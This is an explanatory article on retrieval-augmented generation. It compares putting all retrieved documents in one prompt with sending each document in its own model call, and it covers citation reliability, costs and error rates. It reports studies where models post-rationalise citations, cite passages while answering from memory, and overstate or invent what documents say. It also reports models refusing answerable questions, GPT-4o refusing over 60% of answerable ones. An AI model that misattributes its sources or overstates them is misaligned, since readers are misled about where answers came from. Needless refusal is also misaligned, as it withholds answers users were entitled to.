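# Splitting source documents into separate calls to a language model: citation reliability and multi-document reasoning

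## Documents, prompts and citations: the background

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches texts relevant to a question, and a language model then writes an answer from them. Developers use RAG for web search, legal research and medical question answering, often with citations to the fetched texts.

Such a system usually puts all the documents into one prompt and asks the model for one answer with citations, an approach called joint prompting. It can instead send each document in a separate, isolated call and use ordinary program code to record which document each answer came from. The choice affects how much a reader can rely on a citation and which questions the system can answer.

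### What a model receives in a call

A call is one request to a language model together with its reply. The text in the request is the prompt. In the format described in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the request specifies a model, a maximum reply length and a list of messages. The reply contains the generated text, the reason generation stopped, and a count of input and output tokens (words or pieces of words).

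A language model draws on the prompt and on what it learned in training when it generates a reply. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the context window, the amount of text a model can refer back to as it generates, to a "working memory", and distinguishes it from the training data. Researchers call the knowledge from training parametric memory because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

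By default, nothing carries over from one call to the next. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic tells developers to send the full conversation history every time. A chatbot that seems to remember the start of a conversation has been sent it again. Developers can also add replies to that history that the model never produced. Anthropic has a beta option that stores the conversation on its servers, but developers have to choose it. A fact from a document in one call therefore has no effect on another call unless some program copies it across.

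### Fetching the documents

Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and used a neural network to turn each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. A second network turned the question into a vector of the same length. Each passage's score was the inner product of its vector and the question's vector, which is found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. The few passages with the highest scores went to the model that wrote the answer.

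The design is attractive partly because it is easy to maintain. As *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) points out, the operator can update the system's information by changing the collection of documents, without retraining the model.

A language model still uses its parametric memory when it is given retrieved text. On one set of real search questions, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer. Clues in the passages may account for some of these successes, but a system that could only copy answers from its documents would have scored zero.

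*Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) gives an example, slightly adapted here, of a problem a RAG system can face. A user asks when a coup took place in the capital of DR Congo, and the search returns four documents. Document [2] gives Kinshasa as the capital, and document [4] reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. The other two look relevant but do not help, and such documents are usually called distractors. This is a multi-hop question, one that takes a chain of facts to answer, because the report in [4] answers it only if Kinshasa is known to be the capital. Document [2] is therefore part of the evidence, even though the date appears word for word in [4] and nothing in [2] resembles it.

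### Why readers want citations

A reader given an answer without sources must either trust it or repeat the search. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, call the remedy verifiability, a term borrowed from Wikipedia's editors. An answer is verifiable if citations fully support every statement it makes about the outside world and each citation supports the statement it is attached to. Even statements that seem obvious need citations, because what is obvious to one reader may be new to another. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, also hope that a model required to cite its passages will stay closer to them and make up less.

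A standard RAG system needs a further mechanism to tie its output to particular documents, according to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers on text generation with evidence. In 62% of the papers, the result is an in-line citation, a marker such as [2] straight after the statement. The marker usually leads to a whole document or a paragraph. Citations point to single sentences in only 12% of the papers, so in most systems the reader still has to search the cited text for the evidence.

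### Support and provenance

A citation can be good or bad in two quite different respects, and much of the literature before 2024 measured only the first, support.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) provided the test that many later studies use to decide whether a source supports a statement. A source text P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". In the paper's example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968. The paragraph supports the statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although the reader has to work out his age from the two dates. The statement must be complete before it can be tested. If it is "He was 25 years old", the judge must first use the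 conversation to fill in who "he" is and when he was 25.

A text supports a statement if the text alone, assumed to be accurate, is enough to show that the statement is true. An inaccurate document can therefore fully support a false answer. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other checks.

P may also consist of several texts, and the reader may need several steps of reasoning to get from them to s. In the coup question, for example, [2] and [4] together support the statement that a coup took place in the capital of DR Congo on 28 March 2004, but neither does so alone. However, a reader who already knows that Kinshasa is the capital will accept [4] without [2]. Rashkin and colleagues count such judgements among the difficult ones, because background knowledge varies from person to person.

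A statement's provenance is where it actually came from, which may be one document, several documents, or the model's parametric memory. Readers can check whether a document supports a statement by comparing the two texts, but the comparison doesn't establish provenance, because the model may produce exactly the same words whether it took them from the prompt or from memory.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if the document was also among those the model received and had a causal influence on the statement. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a retrieved document that says so. The citation is faithful if the answer came from the document. But nearly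 every model has this fact in its parametric memory, so it may have produced "Berlin" from there and then picked out a document that agreed. Wallat and colleagues call such a citation, which is correct but unfaithful, post-rationalised. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe the model as attaching its citation to whatever passage looks close enough. Such a model could also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife, which mentions the city but does not support the answer.

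A reader who finds a statement in a reliable cited document has confirmed it, even if the model produced the statement from memory. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026), which traced between 1.2% and 15.7% of citable statements to memory in the six models it tested, argues that a passage cannot confirm a statement it merely agrees with and did not produce. That seems too strong, but such a citation can still mislead readers about what will happen if the document changes. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) gives the example of a medical system that recalls a drug interaction from its training and cites a document that happens to agree. If the hospital later corrects that document, staff will expect the system's answer to change too, and it may not.

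Researchers disagree about what a model should cite when it already knows the answer. Wallat and colleagues want it to cite its own memory or leave the citation out. Buchmann and Gurevych want it to cite the relevant document anyway, because they see the citation as a way for readers to verify the answer. They call this corroborative attribution and distinguish it from contributive attribution, which concerns how much each part of the prompt affected the output, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

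### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall and citation precision are the usual measures of citation quality. Recall is, broadly, the share of the needed evidence that the answer cites, and precision is the share of its citations that support their statements. Both measure only support, so a citation can receive full credit even if it is post-rationalised, meaning that the model chose the source to fit a statement it had already produced.

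A system could reach high recall by citing every page on the internet after every sentence, so precision is used to penalise irrelevant citations. Liu and colleagues used human judges and defined recall as the share of statements that their citations fully support. If an answer has three sentences and only the first has citations, two good and one irrelevant, recall is one third and precision is two thirds, provided the good citations fully support the sentence. Citations that each support only part of a sentence can also count towards precision. For example, if a sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and one cited page supports the first claim and another the second, both citations count because together they support the whole sentence.

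Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a natural language inference model, a classifier that decides whether one text implies another. A statement scores 1 for recall if its cited passages, joined end to end, imply it, and 0 otherwise. If they don't imply it, every citation on the statement also scores 0 for precision. If they do, a citation scores 0 for precision only when its passage does not imply the statement alone and the remaining passages still imply it without that passage. Gao and colleagues chose to count both citations when two passages each imply the statement, since people often cite more than the minimum.

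Buchmann and Gurevych use questions for which the full list of evidence documents is known in advance, so they don't need a judge to decide whether a citation supports an answer. Recall is the share of that list found among the answer's first few citations. Their main score covers only the questions the model answered correctly, which separates citation failure from what they call response failure. If the model dates the coup to 1960, that is response failure, and its citations are irrelevant because no document could support the answer. If it gives 28 March 2004 but cites [3] and [4] instead of [2] and [4], that is citation failure, because the answer is right but the evidence is incomplete.

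The definitions can give very different results for the same output. Suppose the model answers "28 March 2004" and cites only [4], and the judge does not fill in the capital from general knowledge.

| Definition | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: human judges of support | 0 | 0 |
| Gao and colleagues: automatic judge of support | 0 | 0 |
| Buchmann and Gurevych: known list of evidence | 1/2 | 1 |

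Under the first two definitions, the statement is unsupported, so its citation doesn't count as correct either. Under the definition based on the evidence list, the model cited one of the two documents it needed and no unnecessary ones. Recall figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies define recall the same way.

### One prompt or several calls

With the four documents of the coup example, the two arrangements look like this:

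```
JOINT PROMPTING

question + [1] + [2] + [3] + [4]  -->  one call  -->  answer with citations

ISOLATED CALLS

question + [1]  -->  call  -->  finding, code adds label [1]  --+
question + [2]  -->  call  -->  finding, code adds label [2]  --+-->  merge step  -->  result
question + [3]  -->  call  -->  finding, code adds label [3]  --+
question + [4]  -->  call  -->  finding, code adds label [4]  --+
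```

The prompts that Buchmann and Gurevych used are typical of the joint arrangement. They list about twenty paragraphs, each preceded by its number in square brackets, and end with the question. The instructions are to answer from the paragraphs only and, for multi-hop questions, to give the numbers of all the paragraphs a reader needs to verify the answer. The model generates those numbers the same way it generates the rest of the reply, with no mechanism that ties a "[4]" in the reply to the text of paragraph [4].

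An isolated call contains the question and one document. The program that makes the call inserts the document, so it can label the output with its source by a fixed rule, whatever the model writes. A merge step, which may be a few lines of code or another model call, then combines the separate findings into one result.

The idea is as old as RAG. In one of the two designs that Lewis and colleagues tested, RAG-Sequence, the model worked out the probability of a complete answer y to a question x from one document z at a time. The system then added these up, giving each document a weight according to its retrieval score:

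p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), with the sum running over the top retrieved documents.

At no point did the model have two documents in front of it, and the combining was plain arithmetic over finished answers.

Sending each document to the model in a separate call ensures that a finding's label cannot refer to a document outside that call, which joint prompting cannot guarantee. But no call can then combine facts from two documents, and the coup question needs both [2] and [4].

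## How one call per document works, step by step

The procedure needs a search step, a prompt template and a few lines of ordinary code:

```
documents = retrieve(question, n)
findings  = []

for each document in documents:           # these calls can run at the same time
    prompt = instructions + question + title, author, date + document text
    reply  = call_model(prompt)           # status, answer, quote

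    if reply.status is "not found in this document":
        go to the next document
    if reply.quote is empty or does not occur in the document text:
        go to the next document           # or repeat the call once
    add (document.id, reply.answer, reply.quote) to findings

return findings                           # as a list, or on to a merge step
```

Each prompt contains the same question and a different document. The program copies each document's identifier from its own records, so the model never has to write one.

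When a model writes the source identifiers itself, it can get them wrong, as an example from the early documentation of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, shows. *Question Answering with Sources* asks what President Biden said about Stephen Breyer, a retiring Supreme Court judge, in his 2022 State of the Union address. The search returns four passages of the speech, numbered 30, 31, 33 and 20. When all four shared a prompt, the model cited "30-pl", an identifier that no passage had. In a version that asked for the answer in Italian, the model replied that it did not know what Biden had said, then cited three passages. When each passage had its own call and code copied the source, the model gave the right answer and the code attached the right label, 30.

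### Writing the prompt

A prompt for an isolated call might read:

```
Answer the question using only the document below.
If the document does not answer it, set the status to
"not found in this document" and write nothing more.
Otherwise answer in one or two sentences, and copy word for word
the passage that shows the answer.
```

Question: ...
Title, author, date: ...
Text: ...
```

A search usually returns some irrelevant documents, so the model needs a way to report that its document has no answer. Free text works poorly for this. In one of LangChain's Italian examples, each call returned an answer and a score from 0 to 100 for how fully it answered the question. For two of the three irrelevant passages, the model replied that the president had said nothing about Breyer, which was true of the passage but not of the speech. It scored both replies 100, the same as the correct answer. LangChain's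 code sorts the replies by score and returns the top one, and the correct answer won the tie only because its passage came first in the search results.

The same confusion produced a wrong final answer in LangChain's *Question Answering*. A last call combined the four replies and answered that Biden had said nothing about Breyer, although one reply contained Biden's tribute to him. Today's better models would probably avoid this mistake, but a fixed status value is still safer because the program can discard the "not found" replies before a later step ranks or merges the rest.

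The answer should be short because the quote has to support all of it. If the model writes a paragraph but quotes only one sentence, most of the paragraph has no supporting evidence.

The answer and the quote should also go in separate fields, so that the answer can be in the reader's language while the quote stays in the document's language. LangChain's Italian prompts asked for the relevant text in Italian, so the model returned translations of the English speech, and a program could not have found those words in the original.

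### Checking the quote

A model may misquote a document even when the prompt asks for exact text. LangChain's standard prompt for a single passage, *question_prompt_template*, asks the model to "return any relevant text verbatim", but the program still has to check the quote by searching for it in the document text. This takes a fraction of a second and no further model call. A successful search also gives the quote's position, so the citation can point to a sentence instead of a whole document.

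The search should ignore differences that don't affect the wording, such as line breaks, double spaces, curly or straight quotation marks, and words hyphenated at the end of a line in a PDF. Any of these can make an accurate quote fail. But the search should not accept near matches, because a quote that drops the word "not" can differ from the original by only four characters and have the opposite meaning. The program also has to reject empty quotes explicitly, since most programming languages treat an empty string as part of every text. Very short quotes are nearly as useless, because "2004" alone may occur many times in a document.

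A model that selects text instead of generating it cannot misquote, which makes the check unnecessary. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built a question-answering system for more than 114,000 research papers that returns only text spans taken from them. Their own extractor reads a question and a passage and labels each token of the passage as evidence or not. However, the reader has to put the answer together from the highlighted spans.

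### How much text to put in each call

Each call can cover a whole document, a passage or a small group of passages. A whole document gives the model the most context, but a passage leaves the reader less text to check and is much cheaper to process if only a small part of each document matters.

But splitting a document can separate a passage from the words that explain it. In another of LangChain's runs on the Breyer question, the model picked out a description of "a former top litigator in private practice" as relevant. The Miami Herald's report of the speech shows that this was Ketanji Brown Jackson, the judge Biden had nominated to succeed Breyer. LangChain's example split the speech into pieces of up to 1,000 characters with no overlap, which put her name and her description in different pieces. The model could have told from the word "she" that the passage was not about Stephen Breyer,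 but it had no other name to connect to the description.

Putting all four passages into one prompt did not reliably solve the problem either. When LangChain did this and asked for an answer in Italian, the model wrote that Breyer had received a wide range of support, but Biden had said that about Jackson.

Adding the title, author and date to each prompt prevents many such misreadings. A model can't do much with "Revenue rose 12% this year" unless it knows which company wrote it and when. Those details would not have helped with the Breyer question, because all four passages came from the same speech. A passage from the middle of a document also needs its section heading, or the sentence or two before it. Recski and colleagues split papers along section boundaries into pieces of 500 to 5,000 characters, never cut through a table, and put the section and subsection titles at the top of each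 piece. They did this to improve the search, but the titles also help whatever model reads the piece.

Grouping several passages in one call reduces the number of calls, and if they all come from the same document, the label is as certain as before. If they come from different documents, the program can record only which group the answer came from. The quote check can often narrow down which document it was by searching each one in the group for the quoted words. This fails when two documents contain the same sentence, as news stories based on one agency report often do.

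### From LangChain's four methods to current toolkits

LangChain's *CombineDocuments Chains* (2023) described four ways of giving retrieved text to a model. LangChain's names for them are still common.

| Method | What a call contains besides the question | Calls for n passages |
|---|---|---|
| Stuff | All the passages | 1 |
| Map-reduce | One passage; a last call contains the replies | n + 1 or more |
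| Map-rerank | One passage; code keeps the reply with the highest score | n |
| Refine | One passage and the answer so far | n, one after another |

"Stuff" is joint prompting. Map-reduce and map-rerank both use isolated calls but merge the results differently. In LangChain's map-reduce with sources, the model wrote the list of sources itself in the last call, and it produced "30-pl" again, even though each earlier call had contained only one passage. Map-rerank is most similar to the procedure above. LangChain recommended it for questions with "a single simple answer in a single document" and warned that it could not combine information between documents.

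Refine also works through passages one call at a time, but each call after the first includes the answer built from earlier passages, so the passages are not isolated from each other. In one of LangChain's runs, the answer began with Biden's tribute to Breyer and, by the fourth passage, also included the Equality Act and the infrastructure law.

LangChain argued for splitting mainly because a large set of documents didn't fit into one prompt, while separate calls could handle any number of them. That argument is weaker now that Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a million-token context window for most current Claude models, so developers who split documents today more often do it for reliability or cost.

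Current toolkits still support the pattern, but developers usually have to assemble it from parts. LangChain has moved its old methods to a separate package for legacy code. To replace map-rerank, LangChain's *Migrating from MapRerankDocumentsChain* recommends Send, a function in its LangGraph workflow library that starts one parallel call per document. The model returns the answer and the score as separate fields. The guide's example passes on only the text of each document, so the result ("Bob has brown eyes", score 10) doesn't include its source. To keep the source, a developer has to send the document's identifier along with the text.

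LlamaIndex, another widely used toolkit, has an "accumulate" mode that runs the same question separately on each passage. According to LlamaIndex's *Response Synthesizer*, this mode returns the replies joined into one string, which is inconvenient if each reply must keep its own label. The default mode, "compact", packs as many passages into a prompt as will fit. *DocETL* (2024), a system for processing large document collections, stores each reply as a new field in its source document's record, so the two stay together automatically. *LLM×MapReduce* (2024) keeps LangChain's map-reduce but has each call return a structured finding with a confidence score.

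### What it costs

Suppose there are n documents of d tokens each, and the instructions and question take s tokens. A joint prompt contains s + nd tokens, while isolated calls contain n(s + d) in total. The isolated calls use (n − 1)s more tokens because they repeat the instructions and question, and this difference doesn't depend on the length of the documents. With 20 documents and 500 tokens of instructions and question, the difference is 9,500 tokens.

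| | 20 documents of 5,000 tokens | 20 passages of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens, joint | 100,500 | 2,500 |
| Input tokens, isolated | 110,000 | 12,000 |
| Attention comparisons, joint | 5.05 billion | 3.1 million |
| Attention comparisons, isolated | 0.30 billion | 3.6 million |

Repeating the instructions in every call adds about 9% to the input for long documents but makes it almost five times as large for short passages, because most of the input is then repeated instructions.

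The lower half of the table shows the work done by attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. In the standard design, the model compares each token with every token before it, so a prompt of L tokens takes about L²/2 comparisons. Twenty prompts of 5,500 tokens need about one-seventeenth as many comparisons as one prompt of 100,500, because no document is compared with any other. Total computation falls by a smaller factor, because much of the model's other work grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. With the short passages, isolated calls need slightly more comparisons than a single combined call.

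Customers mostly pay by the token, so the saving in attention computation rarely lowers the bill. In December 2026, Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. At that price, the 20 long documents cost 40 cents in a joint call and 44 cents in isolated calls. The short passages cost 1 cent jointly and 5 cents in isolated calls. Output tokens cost five times as much, but 20 replies of 60 tokens each add only 2.4 cents. The total can be far higher if the model reasons at length before each of the 20 replies.

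Some models cost more per token for long prompts, and splitting can then be much cheaper. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, costs 10 cents per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and 50 cents above that. The joint prompt of 100,500 tokens is just over the limit and costs 5 cents, while the isolated calls cost 1.1 cents in total. Cutting 500 tokens from the joint prompt would reduce its cost to 1 cent, so the saving in this example comes from staying under the limit.

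A large collection can cost more in one prompt than in separate calls. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists an input price for that model of $10 per million tokens, which doubles to $20 for prompts over 272,000 input tokens. Sixty documents of 5,000 tokens each would cost about $6.01 in one prompt and $3.30 in separate calls.

### Parallel calls, caching and cheaper models

Isolated calls don't depend on one another, so a program can send them all at once. The reader then waits only for the slowest call and any merge step. Providers limit how many requests a customer can make in a given time, and LangChain warned that sending too many together could cause errors. If nobody is waiting for the answer, the program can use Anthropic's batch service, which processes requests later at half price.

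Prompt caching removes most of the cost of repeated instructions. The provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and charges much less to reuse it when another prompt starts with exactly the same text. The instructions and question must therefore come before the document, as in the template above. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a minimum of 512 tokens for its current models, so it is worth adding 12 tokens to 500-token instructions to qualify. On Opus 5.5, storing 512 tokens once and reusing them 19 times costs about half a cent, compared with 4 cents for sending 500 tokens 20 times at full price. For the 20 short passages, caching cuts the cost of isolated calls from almost five times that of joint prompting to about 1.25 times.

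Caching conflicts with sending all the calls at once, because the stored text becomes available only after the first response starts. The program can send one document first and the other 19 when the first response starts. It can also store the instructions in advance with a request that generates no output, as Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* suggests.

If users ask many questions about the same documents, the order should be reversed, with the document first and the question last. Each document then has its own stored copy, which can be reused whatever else the next search returns. In a joint prompt, a new document near the top changes the beginning of the prompt, so the model has to process everything after it again at full price.

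The largest saving comes from using a cheaper model for the document calls, since finding a relevant sentence in one document is a much narrower task than writing an answer from twenty. If Haiku 5.5 reads the 20 long documents and Opus 5.5 merges 20 findings of 60 tokens, the calls cost just under 2 cents before the final answer, compared with 40 cents for giving everything to Opus.

Recski and colleagues' results suggest that the cheaper model need not be worse at this narrow task. Their extractor has 150 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They compared the words it selected with those human annotators had highlighted, and it achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 53.6. The best of the four large language models they tested scored 48.7. However, the test had only 20 questions and 100 passages, and the four models did not include the strongest commercial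 ones. The extractor was also trained on examples labelled by one of the four, Qwen 3.6 35B, so it still depended on a larger model. Scores near 50 also mean that all these systems often selected different words from the annotators. If a document call misses the relevant sentence, a stronger model in the merge step cannot recover it, because that model reads only the findings.

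## What the split guarantees about a citation, and what it does not

An isolated call contains only one retrieved document, so if the model used any retrieved document in its answer, it used the one named on the answer's label. This holds even for a weak model that misreads the document, because it depends only on what the program put in the prompt.

The guarantee holds only if the program keeps the call isolated. The program breaks it by including the answer so far, as LangChain's refine method does, or by letting the model search the web during the call. The guarantee also covers only the reply to that call. If a second model later rewrites several findings as a paragraph, it can attach a label to the wrong sentence.

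The label rules out the other retrieved documents as sources of the answer, but it doesn't show that the model used the document in the call. The model can answer from parametric memory, the wording of the question, or a mixture of sources. In the coup example, a call that contains only document [4] may well return "28 March 2004" if parametric memory supplies the fact that Kinshasa is the capital. The date came from [4], but the fact about Kinshasa has no citation.

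Nor does the label show that the document supports the answer. When a call about the capital of Germany returns "Berlin", the program attaches the same label in each of these cases:

| What happened in the call | Answer came from the document | Document supports the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The document names Berlin as the capital, and the model read it there | Yes | Yes |
| The document calls Berlin the largest city, and the model took that to mean the capital | Yes | No |
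| The document names Berlin as the capital, but the model answered from memory | No | Yes |
| The document describes Berlin's nightlife, and the model answered from memory | No | No |

The label doesn't help a reader tell these four cases apart. The claim-based summariser CAMS also separates provenance from faithfulness to the source.

### Overconfident readings

A model can use the right document and still overstate what it says. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested the kind of document research that journalists do on ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from a user's documents with citations. They collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. Half were news articles, and most of the rest were legal documents. They asked each tool five questions, from very broad to very specific, and supplied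 10, 100 or 300 documents with each question. ChatGPT accepted at most 100.

Of the 40 responses, 12 contained at least one statement that the documents did not support. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. A few of the errors were invented quotations, but most were overconfident readings. The tools described an article as "written for a general audience" when nothing in the text showed that, and they reported a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers, given at a hearing, as fact. In one of the more serious cases, ChatGPT presented the possible ban as a response to Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited.

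One call per document would not prevent errors like these. If the call contains a report of the hearing, the code attaches the right label, and the quote check passes because the senator's words appear in the text. The answer is still wrong because it leaves out who was speaking. A developer can reduce this risk by adding a field to the reply for who made the claim.

The percentages are rough. One author judged all the responses, the documents covered a single topic, and Hagar and colleagues call their findings "directional". The three tools also differ in their models and in how they handle documents, so the comparison can't show that citations caused NotebookLM's lower rate.

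A document can also come close to an answer without containing it. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, gave models a short page of text about a drug and a multiple-choice question about the disease it treats. For the antibiotic moxifloxacin, the page mentioned only pneumonia. All five models chose a specific bacterial pneumonia, although "Not enough information to tell" was one of the options. The three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered correctly 84% to 95% of the time when the page named the exact disease, but only 45% to 59% of the time when it named just the broader family. The quote check doesn't catch this kind of error either, because the page does contain the word "pneumonia".

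### Answers from memory

To measure how often models answer from memory, Abbas and colleagues put false facts into the documents. They asked the model 800 factual questions, giving it five retrieved passages for each. If a number, usually a date, appeared in both the answer and the passages, they replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. An answer with the false number must have come from the passages. An answer that still gave the original number must have come from memory, because that number was no longer in the prompt. They discarded answers that gave neither number.

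In one case, the edited passages gave 1866 as the start of the Seljuk Empire. The model answered 1037, the true date, but cited two of those passages. Other answers matched the edited text, including one that dated the first iPhone to 1967.

| Model | Parameters | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.2% |
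| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.7% |

Within the Qwen family, larger models tended to answer from memory more often. These models are all small by current standards, and nobody has yet shown that the trend continues in the largest ones. The difference between Qwen and Llama is about as large as the difference between a small Qwen model and one ten times its size.

The rates depend on how far the new number is from the true one. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. It is reasonable for a model to reject an absurd date, and Abbas and colleagues accept that they are partly measuring resistance to contrary evidence. That makes the figures too high as an estimate for ordinary documents. But they could also be too low, because a model that follows a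 passage that contradicts its memory may still rely on memory when the two agree.

An appendix to the study contains the result that matters most for isolated calls. Abbas and colleagues varied the number of passages in the prompt for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Passages in the prompt | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from memory | 9.1% | 9.3% | 8.2% | 7.7% |

The model fell back on memory slightly more often with one passage than with ten, though a gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly half the time (p = 0.47). If a crowded prompt caused the problem, the rate should have been lowest with one passage, so isolation probably does not fix it. The evidence is limited because it comes from one small model and the margin of error is wide enough to hide a moderate effect. The rate at five passages, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 11%.

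The number of worked examples in the prompt made a clearer difference. The rate rose from 5.4% with no examples to 12.6% with four. Those examples taught the model how to write citations. A model in an isolated call doesn't have to write them, so developers can leave the examples out.

Abbas and colleagues used a natural language inference model to check whether the passages supported each answer, but its scores identified the answers from memory no better than chance for any of the six models. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer, which makes sense for ordinary documents.

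But it does not fit their own test, because they had removed the original number from every passage. The 7-billion-parameter model gave 35 answers from memory, and none cited a passage that contained the answer's number. A good support check should have rejected all 35, so the result partly shows that these classifiers miss wrong dates. A plain text search for the number in the cited passage would have flagged all 35, but only 3.5% of the cited answers that came from the passages.

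A program can easily add this search to an isolated call by requiring every number in the answer to appear in the quote. This check would catch an answer from memory that contradicts the document, but not one that agrees with it. It would also reject some sound answers that need arithmetic, such as George Harrison's age when his album came out.

Another possible test is to send the question once with no document and see whether the model gives the same answer. But a model can know an answer without using it. The 7-billion-parameter model could produce the original number unaided for 220 of the questions, yet it followed the edited passages on 191 of them. The test is more useful when the model can't answer unaided, since only 2.9% of its answers to those questions came from memory, compared with 13.2% for the questions it could answer unaided. Abbas and colleagues also built a more sensitive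 detector, which compares the model's probabilities for the number with and without the passages. Even when the detector performed best, more than half of the answers it flagged had come from the passages.

### Citations chosen after the fact

Wallat and colleagues report a much higher figure, with up to 57% of citations post-rationalised. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG, on real search questions with five documents each. They took a short cited phrase from each answer, such as "Carl Weathers" in reply to a question about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. In the Weathers example, they added the name to a document about President Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that document along with the two it had cited before.

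Wallat and colleagues found that the model cited 12% of the altered documents they had picked at random, 57% of those it had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% of those it had cited for something else. They take this as a sign of post-rationalisation.

The 57% is therefore the share of altered documents that the model cited in the worst of three conditions, not the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalised. The model may also have read the answer in a good document and then cited too many others, as the Weathers example suggests. The percentages exclude the 30% to 37% of cases in which the model no longer gave the same phrase, and they all come from one model. Wallat and colleagues call for larger studies with more models.

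In an isolated call, the model can't search several documents for one that matches its answer, because the program has chosen the source before the model writes anything. That removes the behaviour this experiment measured, but citations can still be post-rationalised, because the model can answer from memory when its one document happens to agree.

In a follow-up test similar to an isolated call, Wallat and colleagues gave the model each altered document it had wrongly cited, alone with the question. It still produced the phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, although most of these documents did not contain the fact. The model may have remembered the answer, or the added phrase may have served as a hint. Its answers were unstable in general, since even when given the documents it had originally cited, it produced the same phrase only 30% to 43% of the time. A program that accepted "Carl Weathers"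 as a quote would have approved the Nixon document, so the quote needs to include the words that connect the name to the question.

### Answers from irrelevant documents

Suppose a search returns 20 documents and only one contains the answer. The other 19 calls should all return "not found in this document", and each is a fresh chance for the model to answer anyway. If it does so with probability r in each call, and the calls fail independently, the chance of at least one false answer in m calls is:

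1 − (1 − r)^m

With r = 0.03 and m = 19, this is 1 − 0.97^19, or about 44%. Every false answer is attributed to a real document, so it looks the same as a correct one.

| False-answer rate per call | Chance of at least one in 19 calls | Average number in 19 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.02 |
| 1% | 17% | 0.19 |
| 3% | 44% | 0.57 |
| 10% | 86% | 1.9 |
| 25% | More than 99% | 4.75 |

To keep the chance below 5%, the model would have to answer wrongly in no more than about one call in 370.

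The calls aren't independent, because they share a model and a question, and some questions lead to false answers far more often than others. Suppose the 3% average comes entirely from one question in ten, which draws a false answer from 30% of irrelevant documents. Then only about 10% of questions produce any false answers, but those questions produce nearly six each on average. The six may agree, because they all come from the same model's memory, and a reader could easily mistake them for six sources that confirm the same fact.

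Measured error rates vary widely. *TimeStampEval* (2025) comes closest to testing a call that contains the wrong document. Models received the transcript of one day's debate in the US House of Representatives and had to find sentences from the next day's debate, with instructions to return zeros if a sentence was missing. GPT-5 and two smaller versions of it made no mistakes in 90 attempts each. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite returned a false position for 22% of the longest passages. A model with a true error rate of about 3% could still get a perfect score on 90 attempts, and that rate is enough to produce the 44% above.

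Rayeed and colleagues also tested pages that discussed the right drug but mentioned neither the disease nor its broader family. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters still chose a disease for 14% to 55% of the questions. Many of these choices were correct, although they can't have come from the page. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made more than five correct choices for every wrong one. A list of options makes guessing easier, so the rates may be lower when the model has to write its own answer.

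A clear instruction to decline can greatly reduce unsupported answers. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models five passages, none of which contained the answer. The models answered at most 1% of the questions when the prompt told them to abstain if information was missing. Without that instruction, one of the models answered 26.7% of the questions in one set. But when the passages did contain the answer, the instruction reduced the share of questions the models answered from 91.7% to 79.3%, and nearly half of the answers they gave up had been correct.

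Some models take this caution much too far. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) altered questions and documents to make a reliable answer impossible. With one document per question, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the cases it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. If only one of the 20 documents contains the answer, a wrong refusal on that document loses it.

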